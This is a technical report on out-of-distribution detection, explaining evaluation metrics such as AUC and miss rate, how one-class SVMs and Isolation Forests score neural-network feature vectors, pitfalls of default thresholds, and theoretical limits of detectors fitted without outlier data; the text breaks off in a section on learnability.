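# One-class SVM and Isolation Forest on neural-network features for out-of-distribution detection, compared with supervised detectors

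## Out-of-distribution detection and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike those a machine-learning model was trained on. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that sorts each input into one of a fixed list of classes. An input from the same distribution as the training data is in-distribution (ID), and one from any other distribution is out-of-distribution (OOD). A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags inputs that look OOD, so a person or a fallback routine can handle them.

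Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. For text, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, describe a personal-finance assistant that matches each query to a request it supports. Their unsupported queries include "how are my sports teams doing". If the assistant mistakes such a query for a supported one, the user gets an unrelated reply.

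In both cases the correct class is not one the classifier can choose. Yang and colleagues call this semantic shift, and most OOD research concerns it. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same and only their appearance changes, as when cartoons of cats replace photographs of cats. Developers usually want a classifier to cope with this, so they often would not want a detector to flag it.

### Why the classifier returns a label anyway

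A typical classifier computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities with the softmax function. The probability of class k is e^(z_k) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes, where z_k is the logit for class k. These probabilities always add up to one, with no share for "none of these", so a food classifier given a selfie has to label it as some dish.

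One dish often still gets most of the probability, because the exponential turns small gaps between logits into large gaps between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence in the digit it picked was 91%.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved a general version of this for ReLU networks, a common type built from piecewise linear functions. When almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger number, the network eventually behaves as a single linear function, so the gap between the top logit and the others grows in proportion to the multiplier. For example, scaling logits of 2 and 1 to 20 and 10 raises the leading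 class's probability from 73% to 99.995%. The theorem does not apply directly to images because pixel values have a fixed range, as Hein and colleagues note.

Another reason, unrelated to the softmax, is that training rewards a network only for telling its own classes apart. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network trained on cars and trucks that receives a picture of a dog. If the dog shares whatever separates trucks from cars, the network may confidently output "truck", because nothing in its training required it to represent the difference between a dog and a vehicle.

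### Feature vectors

The detectors compared here work on feature vectors rather than raw pixels or words. A feature vector is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input at a chosen layer.

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to get a feature vector from an image network. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of grids, one for each pattern its filters respond to. Averaging each grid gives one number per grid, so a layer with 512 grids yields a vector of 512 numbers. For text, a small language model can produce the vector. *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection* (Xu, Kang and Lü, 2026) uses one, without modifying it, to convert each utterance into 384 numbers.

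The features can come from any layer. Early layers of an image network respond to edges and textures, and later ones to whole objects. The usual choice is the penultimate layer, just before the logits. The logits and the softmax output can also be used as feature vectors. For a ten-class network, the softmax output is ten numbers that add up to one. Researchers disagree about how much the middle layers add. Gul and colleagues argue that these layers are as informative as the penultimate one and combine several of them. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) tested layers one at a time in networks not trained on the classes at hand and found marginal and inconsistent gains over the final layer.

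The choice of layer limits which OOD inputs a detector can identify. If an ID input and an OOD input produce the same feature vector at that layer, no detector that reads only that layer can tell them apart, no matter how many examples its developer collects.

### Two ways to build a detector

One way to build a detector uses only ID inputs. The developer runs them through the network, collects their feature vectors and fits a model of the region they occupy. A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around most of these vectors. An Isolation Forest repeatedly cuts the feature space at random and treats a point as suspicious if only a few cuts isolate it.

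The other way is to collect OOD inputs as well, label every feature vector ID or OOD, and train a two-class classifier. The OOD examples may be the kind the developer expects in use, or they may come from an unrelated dataset, in which case they are called auxiliary outliers.

A classifier can learn from labelled outliers which differences between feature vectors matter, while a detector fitted only to ID data lacks this information. But the OOD class contains everything that is not ID. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies therefore rarely represent all possible anomalies. For example, a classifier that has learned to separate food from selfies might miss a photographed invoice.

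The names for these methods are inconsistent. Ruff and colleagues call a detector "unsupervised" if its training data carry no labels. Some earlier authors called training on normal examples alone "semi-supervised", which Ruff and colleagues consider confusing; they use that word only for training on unlabelled data plus a few labelled cases. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats novelty detection and one-class classification as the same thing, and likens training with auxiliary outliers to semi-supervised anomaly detection. So a "semi-supervised" detector may or may not have been trained on outliers. Xu and colleagues use "one-class classification" even when there are dozens of known intents, because they count all the known intents as one class. Li and colleagues use "supervised" for methods that need no OOD data, because the underlying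 network learned from class labels.

According to *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in Computer Vision and Beyond* (2022), some authors use the terms anomaly, outlier, novelty and OOD interchangeably, while others distinguish between them. Under one such distinction, if horses are normal, a zebra is an anomaly and a new breed of horse is a novelty.

In this report, an *unsupervised detector*, or one-class detector, is fitted only to ID feature vectors. A *supervised detector* is a classifier trained on feature vectors labelled ID or OOD. These terms refer to how the detector was trained, not how the network that produces the features was trained. An "outlier" is an OOD input.

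### From a score to a decision

Most detectors first produce a number. The *outlier score* is higher the more likely an input is to be OOD, and the detector flags the input if the score exceeds a *threshold*. (Some authors, Gul and colleagues among them, also work with a score that is high for ID inputs. Flipping the sign converts one into the other.)

The detector of Xu and colleagues has both a score and a threshold. It sorts the training utterances for each intent into two clusters, measures how far a new utterance lies from each cluster's centre, and divides that distance by the cluster's radius. The smallest ratio is the outlier score, and the threshold is 1. The radius is the average distance of the cluster's own points from its centre plus a multiple of their standard deviation. Choosing that multiple in effect chooses the threshold, and it is 0.5 for one dataset and 1 for the other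 two.

A detector's *false alarm rate* is the share of ID inputs that it flags, and its *miss rate* is the share of OOD inputs that it fails to flag. As the threshold rises, the false alarm rate falls or stays the same, while the miss rate rises or stays the same.

*Detection error* pools the two kinds of mistake: it is the share of all test inputs, ID and OOD together, that land on the wrong side of the threshold. Accuracy is one minus detection error. If a fraction π of the test inputs are OOD,

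detection error = π × miss rate + (1 − π) × false alarm rate.

The result depends on π, which can make accuracy misleading. With one OOD input in every hundred, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. (Rare outliers also mean that a larger share of the alarms are false.)

To judge a detector without settling on a threshold, researchers vary the threshold across its whole range and plot the share of OOD inputs flagged against the false alarm rate. This plot is the *ROC curve* (receiver operating characteristic), and the area under it is the *AUC*, which many papers write as AUROC. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen ID input, with ties counting half. One can therefore compute it without the curve, by comparing every OOD score with every ID score and finding how often the OOD score is higher. Random scores would give an AUC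 of 0.5, and an AUC of 1.0 means that every OOD input scores higher than every ID input.

Most papers also report a measure at one fixed point on the curve. The *miss rate at 5% false alarms* is the fraction of OOD inputs that the detector fails to flag when its threshold is set to flag 5% of ID inputs.

### Which class is "positive"

Papers seldom use those plain names. They usually refer to true and false positives, but they disagree about which class is positive, so "false positive" can mean opposite mistakes in different papers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced a widely used detector called ODIN, treats ID as the positive class, while Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) treat OOD as positive in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*.

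| What happens | ID is positive | OOD is positive |
|---|---|---|
| The detector flags an ID input (false alarm) | false negative | false positive |
| The detector lets an OOD input through (miss) | false positive | false negative |
| "FPR at 95% TPR" measures | miss rate at 5% false alarms | false alarm rate at 5% misses |

FPR and TPR in the last row stand for false and true positive rate. A paper could report either of the two measures in that row under the same heading, but their values can differ widely. Suppose that 90 of 100 OOD inputs score above every ID input and the other 10 score below every ID input. At a 5% false alarm rate, the detector misses 10% of the OOD inputs. To miss only 5%, it would have to flag five of the ten lowest-scoring OOD inputs and therefore every ID input, which is a false alarm rate of 100%.

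*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reports this mismatch between published papers, some of which never state which class they count as positive. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, correctly defines the measure as the share of OOD inputs taken for ID, but then says that it reflects a tendency to "false alarms", when it counts misses. The AUC is not affected, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores does not change the result of any comparison between an ID and an OOD input.

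### A perfect AUC with half the answers wrong

Suppose a detector gives 100 ID inputs outlier scores between 0.30 and 0.40, and 100 OOD inputs scores between 0.42 and 0.48. Every OOD score is higher than every ID score, so all 10,000 comparisons between them are correct and the AUC is 1.0. But with a threshold of 0.5, which software might supply by default, the detector flags nothing. It misses every OOD input, and its accuracy is 50%. With a threshold of 0.41, it classifies all 200 inputs correctly.

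| Threshold | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 0.41 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 0.395 | 5% | 0% | 97.5% | 1.0 |
| 0.29 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 1.0 |

The last column never changes because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.09 to every score preserves the order, but a threshold of 0.5 now falls in the gap between the two groups and accuracy is 100%. Doubling the original scores instead puts all of them above 0.5, so the detector flags everything and accuracy returns to 50%, this time because of false alarms. A perfect AUC means only that at least one error-free threshold exists, as Humblot-Renaux and colleagues put it, and that threshold still has to be found.

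Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier also shows that confidence scores can rank inputs well even when their values are wrong. Its average confidence on pure noise is 91%, which is far too high. But its confidence on real digits tends to be even higher, so ranking inputs by confidence separates digits from noise with an AUC of 0.90.

A low AUC limits a detector's accuracy at every threshold. On an even mix of ID and OOD inputs, accuracy cannot exceed (1 + AUC)/2, so a detector with an AUC of 0.6 can be at most 80% accurate.

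Published figures for "detection error" also need careful reading, because they often assume a well-placed threshold. The ODIN paper measures the error at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) uses the lowest error that any threshold could achieve, with the two classes weighted equally. For the detector in the table, the first definition gives 2.5% and the second gives 0%, but deploying it with a threshold of 0.5 would give an error of 50%.

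The 0.395 row illustrates one way to set a threshold without any outliers. The developer sets aside some ID inputs as a *calibration set* and puts the threshold where 5% of their scores lie above it. This controls false alarms, but the developer still doesn't know how many OOD inputs the detector will miss. There were no misses in this example only because every OOD score was higher than every ID score.

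Real features come with no such guarantee, so the first question is whether a detector fitted without outliers can separate outliers from in-distribution inputs at all. If it can, the second question is why a high AUC so often comes with low accuracy. If setting the threshold with labelled outliers fixes this, the third question is how many are needed.

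## How the one-class SVM and the Isolation Forest work on neural-network features

A one-class SVM and an Isolation Forest are both fitted to the same table, which has one row for each of n ID training inputs and one column for each of d features. They compute outlier scores in very different ways, and their default software thresholds are often poor.

### The one-class SVM

An ordinary support vector machine finds the flat boundary that leaves the widest margin between examples of two classes. ID inputs alone provide no second class, so *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues, 2000) uses the origin, the point where every coordinate is zero, in place of one.

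Raw feature vectors may lie all around the origin, and then no flat boundary can separate them from it. The method therefore maps each vector x to a point Φ(x) in another space, usually one with far more dimensions. It never computes Φ(x) directly. It needs only the inner product of two mapped points, which a function called a kernel supplies. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−γ‖x − y‖²),

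which equals 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The setting γ (gamma) controls how fast it falls. Every mapped point has length 1, because k(x, x) = 1, and any two form an acute angle, because k is always positive. So a hyperplane (a flat boundary in many dimensions) can always separate them from the origin.

To find the hyperplane, the method solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + (1/(νn)) Σ ξ_i − ρ

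subject to w·Φ(x_i) ≥ ρ − ξ_i and ξ_i ≥ 0 for every training point i.

Here w is a vector perpendicular to the hyperplane and ρ is an offset. The distance from the origin to the hyperplane is ρ/‖w‖, so a small ‖w‖ and a large ρ move the hyperplane out towards the data. The slack ξ_i measures how far point i falls short of the boundary. A small ν penalizes slack heavily, so the boundary takes in nearly all the points.

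The solution is a kernel-weighted sum minus the offset:

f(x) = Σ α_i k(x_i, x) − ρ.

Inputs with positive f(x) lie inside the boundary and those with negative f(x) lie outside, so −f(x) can serve as the outlier score. The weights α_i add up to one, and each lies between 0 and 1/(νn). Only the support vectors, which are the training points with weights above zero, contribute to the sum.

The cap on the weights explains what ν does. A training point outside the boundary always has the maximum weight, 1/(νn). Since the weights add up to one, at most νn points can have the maximum, so ν is an upper bound on the share of training points outside. At least νn points must have nonzero weight for the total to reach one, so ν is also a lower bound on the share of support vectors. Schölkopf and colleagues proved that both shares approach ν as the training set grows, under mild conditions. On one of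 their small two-dimensional problems, ν = 0.5 left 47% of the points outside and made 59% support vectors, while ν = 0.1 left 3% outside and made 24% support vectors.

The documentation for *OneClassSVM* in the Python library scikit-learn has an example small enough to check by hand. The training data are the five values 0, 0.44, 0.45, 0.46 and 1, with γ = 1 and ν = 0.5, so no weight can exceed 1/(0.5 × 5) = 0.4. The values 0 and 1 get 0.4 each, 0.44 gets the remaining 0.2, and the other two get zero. The weighted sum is 0.71 at 0, 0.69 at 1 and about 0.82 at the three middle values. The offset is also about 0.82, so 0 and 1 fall outside the boundary. They are two of the five points, which is within the 50% bound. The library prints sums 2.5 times as large because it scales the weights differently. The most extreme points have the largest weights because they determine where the boundary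 lies.

At ν = 1 the cap falls to 1/n, and n weights of at most 1/n can add up to one only if each is exactly 1/n. The sum is then a plain average,

(1/n) Σ k(x_i, x),

which is a kernel density estimate, also called a Parzen estimate, up to a constant factor. It amounts to placing a Gaussian bump on every training point and averaging the bumps, so at ν = 1 the detector ranks inputs by estimated density.

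Lowering ν changes how the one-class SVM ranks inputs. In the five-value example, the sums for two new inputs, −0.1 and 1.05, are 0.701 and 0.685 with ν = 1, so 1.05 looks more like an outlier. With ν = 0.5 the sums are 0.665 and 0.670, so −0.1 looks more like one. Schölkopf and colleagues showed a similar effect in their toy problem, where a few stray points in one corner barely influenced the function at ν = 0.5 but clearly influenced it at ν = 0.1.

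Schölkopf and colleagues designed the one-class SVM to find one region that holds a chosen share of the data, which they argued is easier than estimating the density everywhere. Ruff and colleagues describe the target as a density level set, the smallest region that contains that share of ID inputs. But the AUC also depends on the order of scores far from the boundary, which the fitting procedure does not optimize.

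Schölkopf and colleagues also tested the detector on scanned handwritten digits. Most of the twenty digits with the highest outlier scores were atypical or mislabelled. The detector could find labelling errors because each digit's label had been appended to its pixels as ten extra numbers. Without those numbers, a well-written 3 labelled as an 8 would look like any other 3, and changing ν would not reveal the error.

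### Kernel width

The value of γ decides how close two feature vectors must be to count as similar. scikit-learn's default, "scale", sets

γ = 1/(d × v),

where v is the variance of all the entries in the training table pooled together. Suppose the features are independent, with the same mean and the same variance σ². Two random ID points then differ by 2σ² per feature on average in squared distance, or 2dσ² in total. Multiplying by γ leaves 2, so the kernel value of two typical points is about exp(−2) = 0.135, whatever the number of features.

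In a real network the features have different means. Those differences inflate the pooled variance, which lowers γ and brings typical kernel values closer to 1.

Classifier features also tend to cluster by class. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and differences between them account for half of each feature's variance. The kernel value is about 0.37 for two typical points in the same class and 0.12 for two in different classes. But nine tenths of the training points belong to classes other than the input's, so at ν = 1 those points together contribute about three quarters of its density estimate. With the default width, the detector would treat the ten clusters largely as one broad cloud, and might give a fairly low outlier score to an input that falls between them.

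A narrower kernel follows the clusters more closely, up to a point. If γ is ten times the default, the typical kernel value drops from exp(−2) to exp(−20), about two in a billion. Each training point is then similar only to itself, so its weighted sum and the offset are both about 1/n. A new input has a sum close to zero whether it is ID or OOD, so the detector flags it. In exact arithmetic, these sums would still rank inputs, mostly by distance to the nearest training point. With an even narrower kernel, rounding gives every new input the same score, and the AUC falls to 0.5.

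A very wide kernel has the opposite fault and takes in the empty space between clusters. *One-class Classification* describes a related detector that encloses the training data in the smallest possible sphere, and Schölkopf and colleagues note that it is equivalent to theirs for Gaussian kernels. As the kernel widens, the sphere detector's solution changes from a Parzen density estimate to a plain sphere, which would enclose ten clusters along with the space between them.

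Choosing a width between these extremes is hard without outliers to test on. Schölkopf and colleagues left this choice as an open problem, and the "scale" setting is effectively a guess based only on the variance of the features.

### The Isolation Forest

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, took a different route. Earlier methods built a profile of normal points and reported whatever did not fit. Liu and colleagues instead measured how easily random cuts isolate a point, on the idea that outliers are few and unusual and so need fewer cuts. With the defaults of scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the procedure builds 100 trees, each as follows:

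1. Draw 256 training points at random.
2. Pick one feature at random, then pick a cut value at random between the smallest and largest values of that feature among the points.
3. Put the points below the cut on one side and the rest on the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each side until a group holds a single point or only identical points, or until 8 cuts have led to it.

The limit of 8 is the base-2 logarithm of 256, the depth of a tree that halves the points at every cut.

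To score a new input, the software follows it down each tree and counts the cuts along the way to get the path length h. If the input ends in a group of several training points, the software adds the average number of further cuts needed to separate a group of that size. For example, a group of 11 points adds about 4 cuts, so an input that reaches such a group after 8 cuts has a path length of about 12.

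The score averages the path length over all the trees and rescales it:

score = 2^(−E[h]/c(n)), with c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n.

In this formula, n is the number of points per tree, and H(i) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, roughly ln(i) + 0.577. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that c(n) is the average length of an unsuccessful search in a binary search tree, which has the same shape as an isolation tree. For n = 256, c(n) is about 10.25, so a mean path of 5 scores 0.71, a mean path of 10.25 scores 0.5, and a mean path of 12 scores 0.44.

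For a single feature, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, derived the exact expected path length, ignoring the depth limit. If the training values in increasing order are x_1, …, x_n, the expected path of x_i is

Σ (x_j − x_{j−1})/(x_i − x_{j−1}) for j = 2 to i, plus Σ (x_j − x_{j−1})/(x_j − x_i) for j = i + 1 to n.

Each term is the gap between two neighbouring training values, divided by the distance from x_i to the far end of that gap. A gap next to x_i contributes exactly 1. The smallest and largest values have one such gap and all others have two, so these gaps add 1 to the path length of a point at the edge and 2 to that of any other point.

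Zheng and colleagues also proved that a new input between two training values has a path length interpolated between theirs. A new input beyond the largest value has exactly the same path as the largest value, because every cut falls inside the training range and leaves both on the same side. Suppose the ID training values are 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10:

| Input | Expected path length | Distance to the nearest other training value |
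|---|---|---|
| 1 (ID) | 3.09 | 1 |
| 0 (ID, at the edge) | 2.46 | 1 |
| 5 (OOD, in the gap) | 2.77 | 3 |
| 1,000 (OOD, far outside) | 2.46 | 990 |

The forest ranks 5 as more normal than the training value 0, although 5 lies in the middle of an empty gap. Zheng and colleagues similarly conclude from their theory that the forest is less sensitive to central anomalies than a nearest-neighbour detector. The forest does little better on the value 1,000, which it scores the same as the edge of the training data.

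This second weakness comes from fitting the forest without outliers. If 1,000 were one of the training values, most cuts would land in the huge gap below it, and its expected path length would be 1.01. Liu and colleagues reported that the method also works when the training set contains no anomalies, which can well be true when there are many features. An input beyond the training range in most features lands at the edge in nearly every cut, while few ID inputs are extreme in so many features at once. But the score still cannot reflect how far outside the range the input lies.

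### What many features do

The penultimate layer of a large image network may have 2,048 features. A path through a tree makes at most 8 cuts, each on one randomly chosen feature, so 100 trees make at most 800 random choices for any given input. The chance that no tree tests a particular feature is at least (1 − 1/2,048)^800, or about 68%. If an OOD input is unusual in that feature alone, the forest will probably miss it.

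Outliers that show up only in a combination of features are even harder for the forest to detect. *AIDA* (Souto Arias, Oosterlee and Cirillo, 2022) attributes the forest's poor performance on them to the small chance of picking the right features at random. With 2,048 features, the chance that a path of 8 cuts uses both features in a particular pair is about 1 in 75,000.

*Deep Isolation Forest for Anomaly Detection* (2022) notes that the original forest considers only one dimension at each cut, which can make unusual combinations of common values hard to detect. Suppose the ID data form two clusters in two features, one around (0, 0) and the other around (10, 10). An input at (0, 10) is in neither cluster, but each of its values is common in the training data. A cut between the clusters on the first feature puts this input with the cluster at (0, 0). Later cuts fall within that cluster's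 narrow range, so the input gets the same path as a point on the cluster's edge. Cao and colleagues describe this as a known limitation of axis-parallel cuts, and several later variants use tilted cuts or spheres to avoid it.

A one-class SVM can detect the outlier (0, 10) if its kernel is narrow enough, because the distance it uses combines both features. But that distance also includes every other feature, even those where the outlier has ordinary values. *High Dimensional Outlier Detection Survey* describes how noise in many ordinary dimensions can hide a real deviation in a few.

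If a network has 2,048 independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, the squared distance of an ID point from the centre is about 2,048, with a standard deviation of 64. An OOD input shifted by five standard deviations in one feature adds only 25 to the squared distance, which is too small to stand out from that variation. A shift of one standard deviation in each of 200 features adds 200, about three times the standard deviation of the squared distance, and a one-class SVM can detect that. An Isolation Forest would have difficulty detecting it because a path of 8 cuts tests, on average, fewer than one of those 200 features.

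Liu and colleagues said that their method, the Isolation Forest, copes well with many irrelevant features. This is most plausible when outliers deviate strongly in a large share of the features, because a few randomly chosen features are then likely to include some that deviate. Only experiments can show whether OOD inputs deviate this way in a network's features, since that depends on the network, the layer and the kind of outlier.

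### The default thresholds

By default, scikit-learn's Isolation Forest flags every input that scores above 0.5, which corresponds to a mean path shorter than 10.25. (The library reverses the sign of its scores, so its threshold is −0.5.) With 256 points per tree and at most 8 cuts, the longest possible path is about 18, so no input can score below about 0.29. The documented reason for the threshold, however, is that inliers score close to 0 and outliers close to 1, ignoring the sign. ID inputs usually score near 0.5, and the shape of the data determines whether they score above or below it. In a published comparison on softmax outputs, described later, this default flagged no inputs.

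The contamination setting replaces 0.5 with a threshold taken from the training scores. With contamination at 0.05, 5% of the training points score above the threshold. The name refers to the share of outliers in the training data, but when those data are all ID, the setting is a target for the false alarm rate. Version 0.22 of the library changed the default from 0.1 to "auto", so a study that relied on the default may have used either rule, depending on its age.

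The contamination parameter changes only the threshold. The trees, scores and ranking stay the same, so with the same random seed, the AUC is identical at contamination values of 0.01 and 0.4.

For the one-class SVM, scikit-learn sets ν to 0.5 by default. Since the share of training points outside approaches ν as the data grow, a detector with this setting can flag about half of all ID inputs. Suppose its AUC is 1.0. With the threshold in the middle of the ID scores, the miss rate is then zero. On an even mix,

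detection error = 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25,

so the accuracy is about 75%. If only one input in a hundred is OOD, accuracy falls to about 50%, and the detector raises roughly fifty false alarms for every real outlier.

Lowering ν from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces false alarms but also changes the fitted function. The cap on each weight rises from 2/n to 20/n, fewer points need to be support vectors, and the ranking can change, as it did for −0.1 and 1.05, so the AUC may go up or down. A developer who prefers the ranking at ν = 0.5 can keep it and set the threshold on a calibration set. The same procedure works for the Isolation Forest, and is safer than setting the threshold with the contamination parameter because the calibration inputs were not used to build the trees.

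### Cost

A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel is slow to train on large datasets because it uses similarities between pairs of training points. For example, 50,000 training inputs with 2,048 features each form about 1.25 billion pairs, and computing the similarity of each pair requires a pass over all 2,048 features. The total work grows with the square of the number of inputs and in proportion to the number of features. Solvers can avoid computing or storing all the similarities at once, but training still becomes slow as the dataset grows. scikit-learn offers a linear version that trains by stochastic gradient descent.

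With default settings, an Isolation Forest builds 100 trees from up to 256 training points each, so it uses at most 25,600 points, however many there are. Each cut uses a single feature, so extra features add little to the computation or memory needed to build the trees, apart from the memory that holds the data.

The difference in computation is just as large when the detectors score new inputs. With ν = 0.5, at least 25,000 of the training points are support vectors, and comparing one input with all of them takes about 51 million multiplications. The forest needs at most 800 comparisons. It tests few features, which keeps the computation small but also means it can miss an unusual one.

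### Nearest-neighbour and Mahalanobis scores

Later studies often compare these two detectors with simpler ones that also need no OOD examples, such as the nearest-neighbour detector. It stores the training vectors and scores a new input by its distance from the closest ones. Zheng and colleagues use the average distance to the k nearest training points, while other versions use only the distance to the kth nearest. In the six-value example above, with k = 1, this score ranks both 5 and 1,000 as stranger than any training value.

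The Mahalanobis score is the distance from the mean of the training data, adjusted for how much the features vary and how they move together. The squared distance of an input x is (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ), where μ is the mean and Σ is the covariance matrix. If two features almost always rise and fall together, an input where one is high and the other low has a large distance, even if neither value is unusual by itself. For classifier features, a common version computes a separate mean for each class and uses the distance to the nearest one. This version requires class labels for the ID inputs but no outliers.

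## Theory: what can be guaranteed without out-of-distribution data

A detector fitted only to ID inputs uses information about just one of the two distributions it has to separate. The best score available to a developer who knows both distributions provides a baseline for judging how much this limits the detector.

### The best possible score

Let p(x) be the density of ID inputs at a feature vector x, meaning how thickly they cluster there, and let q(x) be the density of OOD inputs. The best outlier score is the ratio

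r(x) = q(x)/p(x).

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 theorem in statistics, no score has a lower miss rate at the same false alarm rate than the ratio of OOD density to ID density. Flagging a region of feature space adds its share of ID inputs to the false alarm rate and catches its share of OOD inputs. Suppose one region holds 5% of ID inputs and 50% of OOD inputs, while another holds 4% of each. If the false alarm rate can be at most 5%, flagging the first region catches half the OOD inputs and flagging the second catches 4%. A detector that starts with the region holding the smallest share of ID inputs would choose the second.

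The general proof is short. Let A be the set of inputs with r(x) > t, and let B be any other set that holds no more of the ID inputs than A does. Inputs in both sets cancel out. Those only in A have q > t·p and those only in B have q ≤ t·p, so

(OOD share of A) − (OOD share of B) ≥ t × [(ID share of A) − (ID share of B)] ≥ 0.

Paplhám and colleagues note that the same ratio is optimal whether a developer caps one kind of error or weighs the two kinds against each other; only the threshold changes. The threshold that minimises detection error is r = 1 when half the inputs are OOD and r = 99 when one in a hundred is.

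A supervised detector estimates this ratio. With equal numbers of ID and OOD training examples, an ideal classifier gives each input a probability of r/(1 + r) of being OOD, which ranks inputs in the same order as r. But q describes the outliers in the training set, which may differ from those in deployment.

### When low ID density is the right score

We can estimate p from ID data, but not q. If outliers are spread evenly over the feature space, q is constant, so r rises whenever p falls. Flagging the inputs with the lowest ID density is then optimal.

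*A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) proves a more general version. If the density of normal data is measured relative to a chosen reference distribution, flagging low density is the best way to separate normal data from outliers drawn from that reference. Many popular methods, including Parzen and nearest-neighbour density estimates, implicitly use a uniform reference. So does the one-class SVM with ν = 1, which ranks inputs by a Parzen estimate. These detectors need no outliers for training, but their rankings still assume that outliers are uniformly distributed.

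What counts as "evenly spread" also depends on how the developer measures the features. If the developer replaces each value of a feature with its percentile among ID inputs, the ID density of that feature becomes flat, and low density can no longer separate OOD inputs from ID inputs. The ratio between p and q stays the same because the change rescales both equally. Li and colleagues make this point about changes of coordinates in general.

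Low density can also be the right score for some uneven outliers, such as a normal distribution with the same centre as the ID data but a wider spread. For a narrower one it is the worst possible score. Suppose a single feature is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for ID inputs, and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 for OOD inputs. The ID density is highest at 0, so a low-density score ranks inputs by their distance from 0. But the ratio is

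r(x) = 10 × exp(−49.5x²),

which is also highest at 0. The best ranking is therefore the exact reverse of the low-density ranking. The low-density score has an AUC of arctan(0.1)/90°, with the angle in degrees, or 5.7/90 = 0.063.

| Outlier score | AUC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low ID density | 0.06 | 100% |
| Density ratio | 0.94 | 53% |

Even the ratio misses about half the outliers at 5% false alarms, because the two distributions overlap.

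Something similar happens with real images. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (Yoon, Choi and colleagues, 2022) tested Glow and PixelCNN++, two generative models that estimate the density of whole images. The ID images came from CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the outliers were photographs of house numbers. Using low density as the outlier score gave AUCs of 0.069 and 0.076. Reversing the scores would raise both to about 0.93. But when the outliers were photographs of celebrities, the AUCs were 0.54 and 0.64, so reversing the scores would make them worse than chance. The developer cannot determine which direction to use from ID data alone.

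A more accurate estimate of p does not necessarily improve OOD detection either. Li and colleagues give an example in which ID values have mean 0 and OOD values have mean 2, both normal with standard deviation 1. Scoring by the true ID density gives an AUC of 0.86. The best score is the value itself, which gives an AUC of 0.92, but a density model can reproduce that ranking only by placing the centre of the ID data infinitely far to the left. They also found that OOD detection on the features of an ImageNet classifier steadily improved as they made a density model of the ID features less accurate by moving its covariance matrices towards the identity.

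### Impossibility results

In these examples a better score exists, and the developer lacks the information to choose it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that every score has this problem with some outliers, under four premises:

1. The detector judges one input at a time.
2. It reduces the input to a single score, which may draw on perfect knowledge of the ID distribution.
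3. Inputs that differ can have the same score.
4. Outliers may come from any distribution other than the ID one.

For any such score, some OOD distribution produces exactly the same distribution of scores as ID inputs. The detector then has an AUC of 0.5 and, at a 5% false-alarm rate, misses 95% of the outliers. More ID data cannot change this, because the theorem holds even when the ID distribution is known perfectly.

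Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with two independent, normally distributed features. They create outliers by moving each ID point to the line where the two features are equal, keeping its distance from the origin. These outliers are easy to see on a plot because they all lie on one line. But the ID density depends only on distance from the origin, so a density score cannot separate them from ID inputs. A score based on the difference between the two features would separate them perfectly, but it would miss other outliers.

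*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) proposed fixing density scores by flagging inputs whose density is unusually high or low. This solves the narrow-cluster problem when there are many features. In the earlier example of 2,048 independent features, the squared distance of ID inputs from the centre is about 2,048. For outliers with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each feature instead of 1, it is about 20, so their density is far too high to be typical of ID inputs. This test cannot detect the outliers on the diagonal line either, because they have exactly the same densities as ID inputs.

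*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) studies whether an algorithm can learn to detect outliers from a growing supply of labelled ID inputs. It defines detection as learnable for a family of possible pairs of ID and OOD distributions if a single algorithm gets as close as desired to the lowest error its class of classifiers allows, at a rate that holds for every pair.

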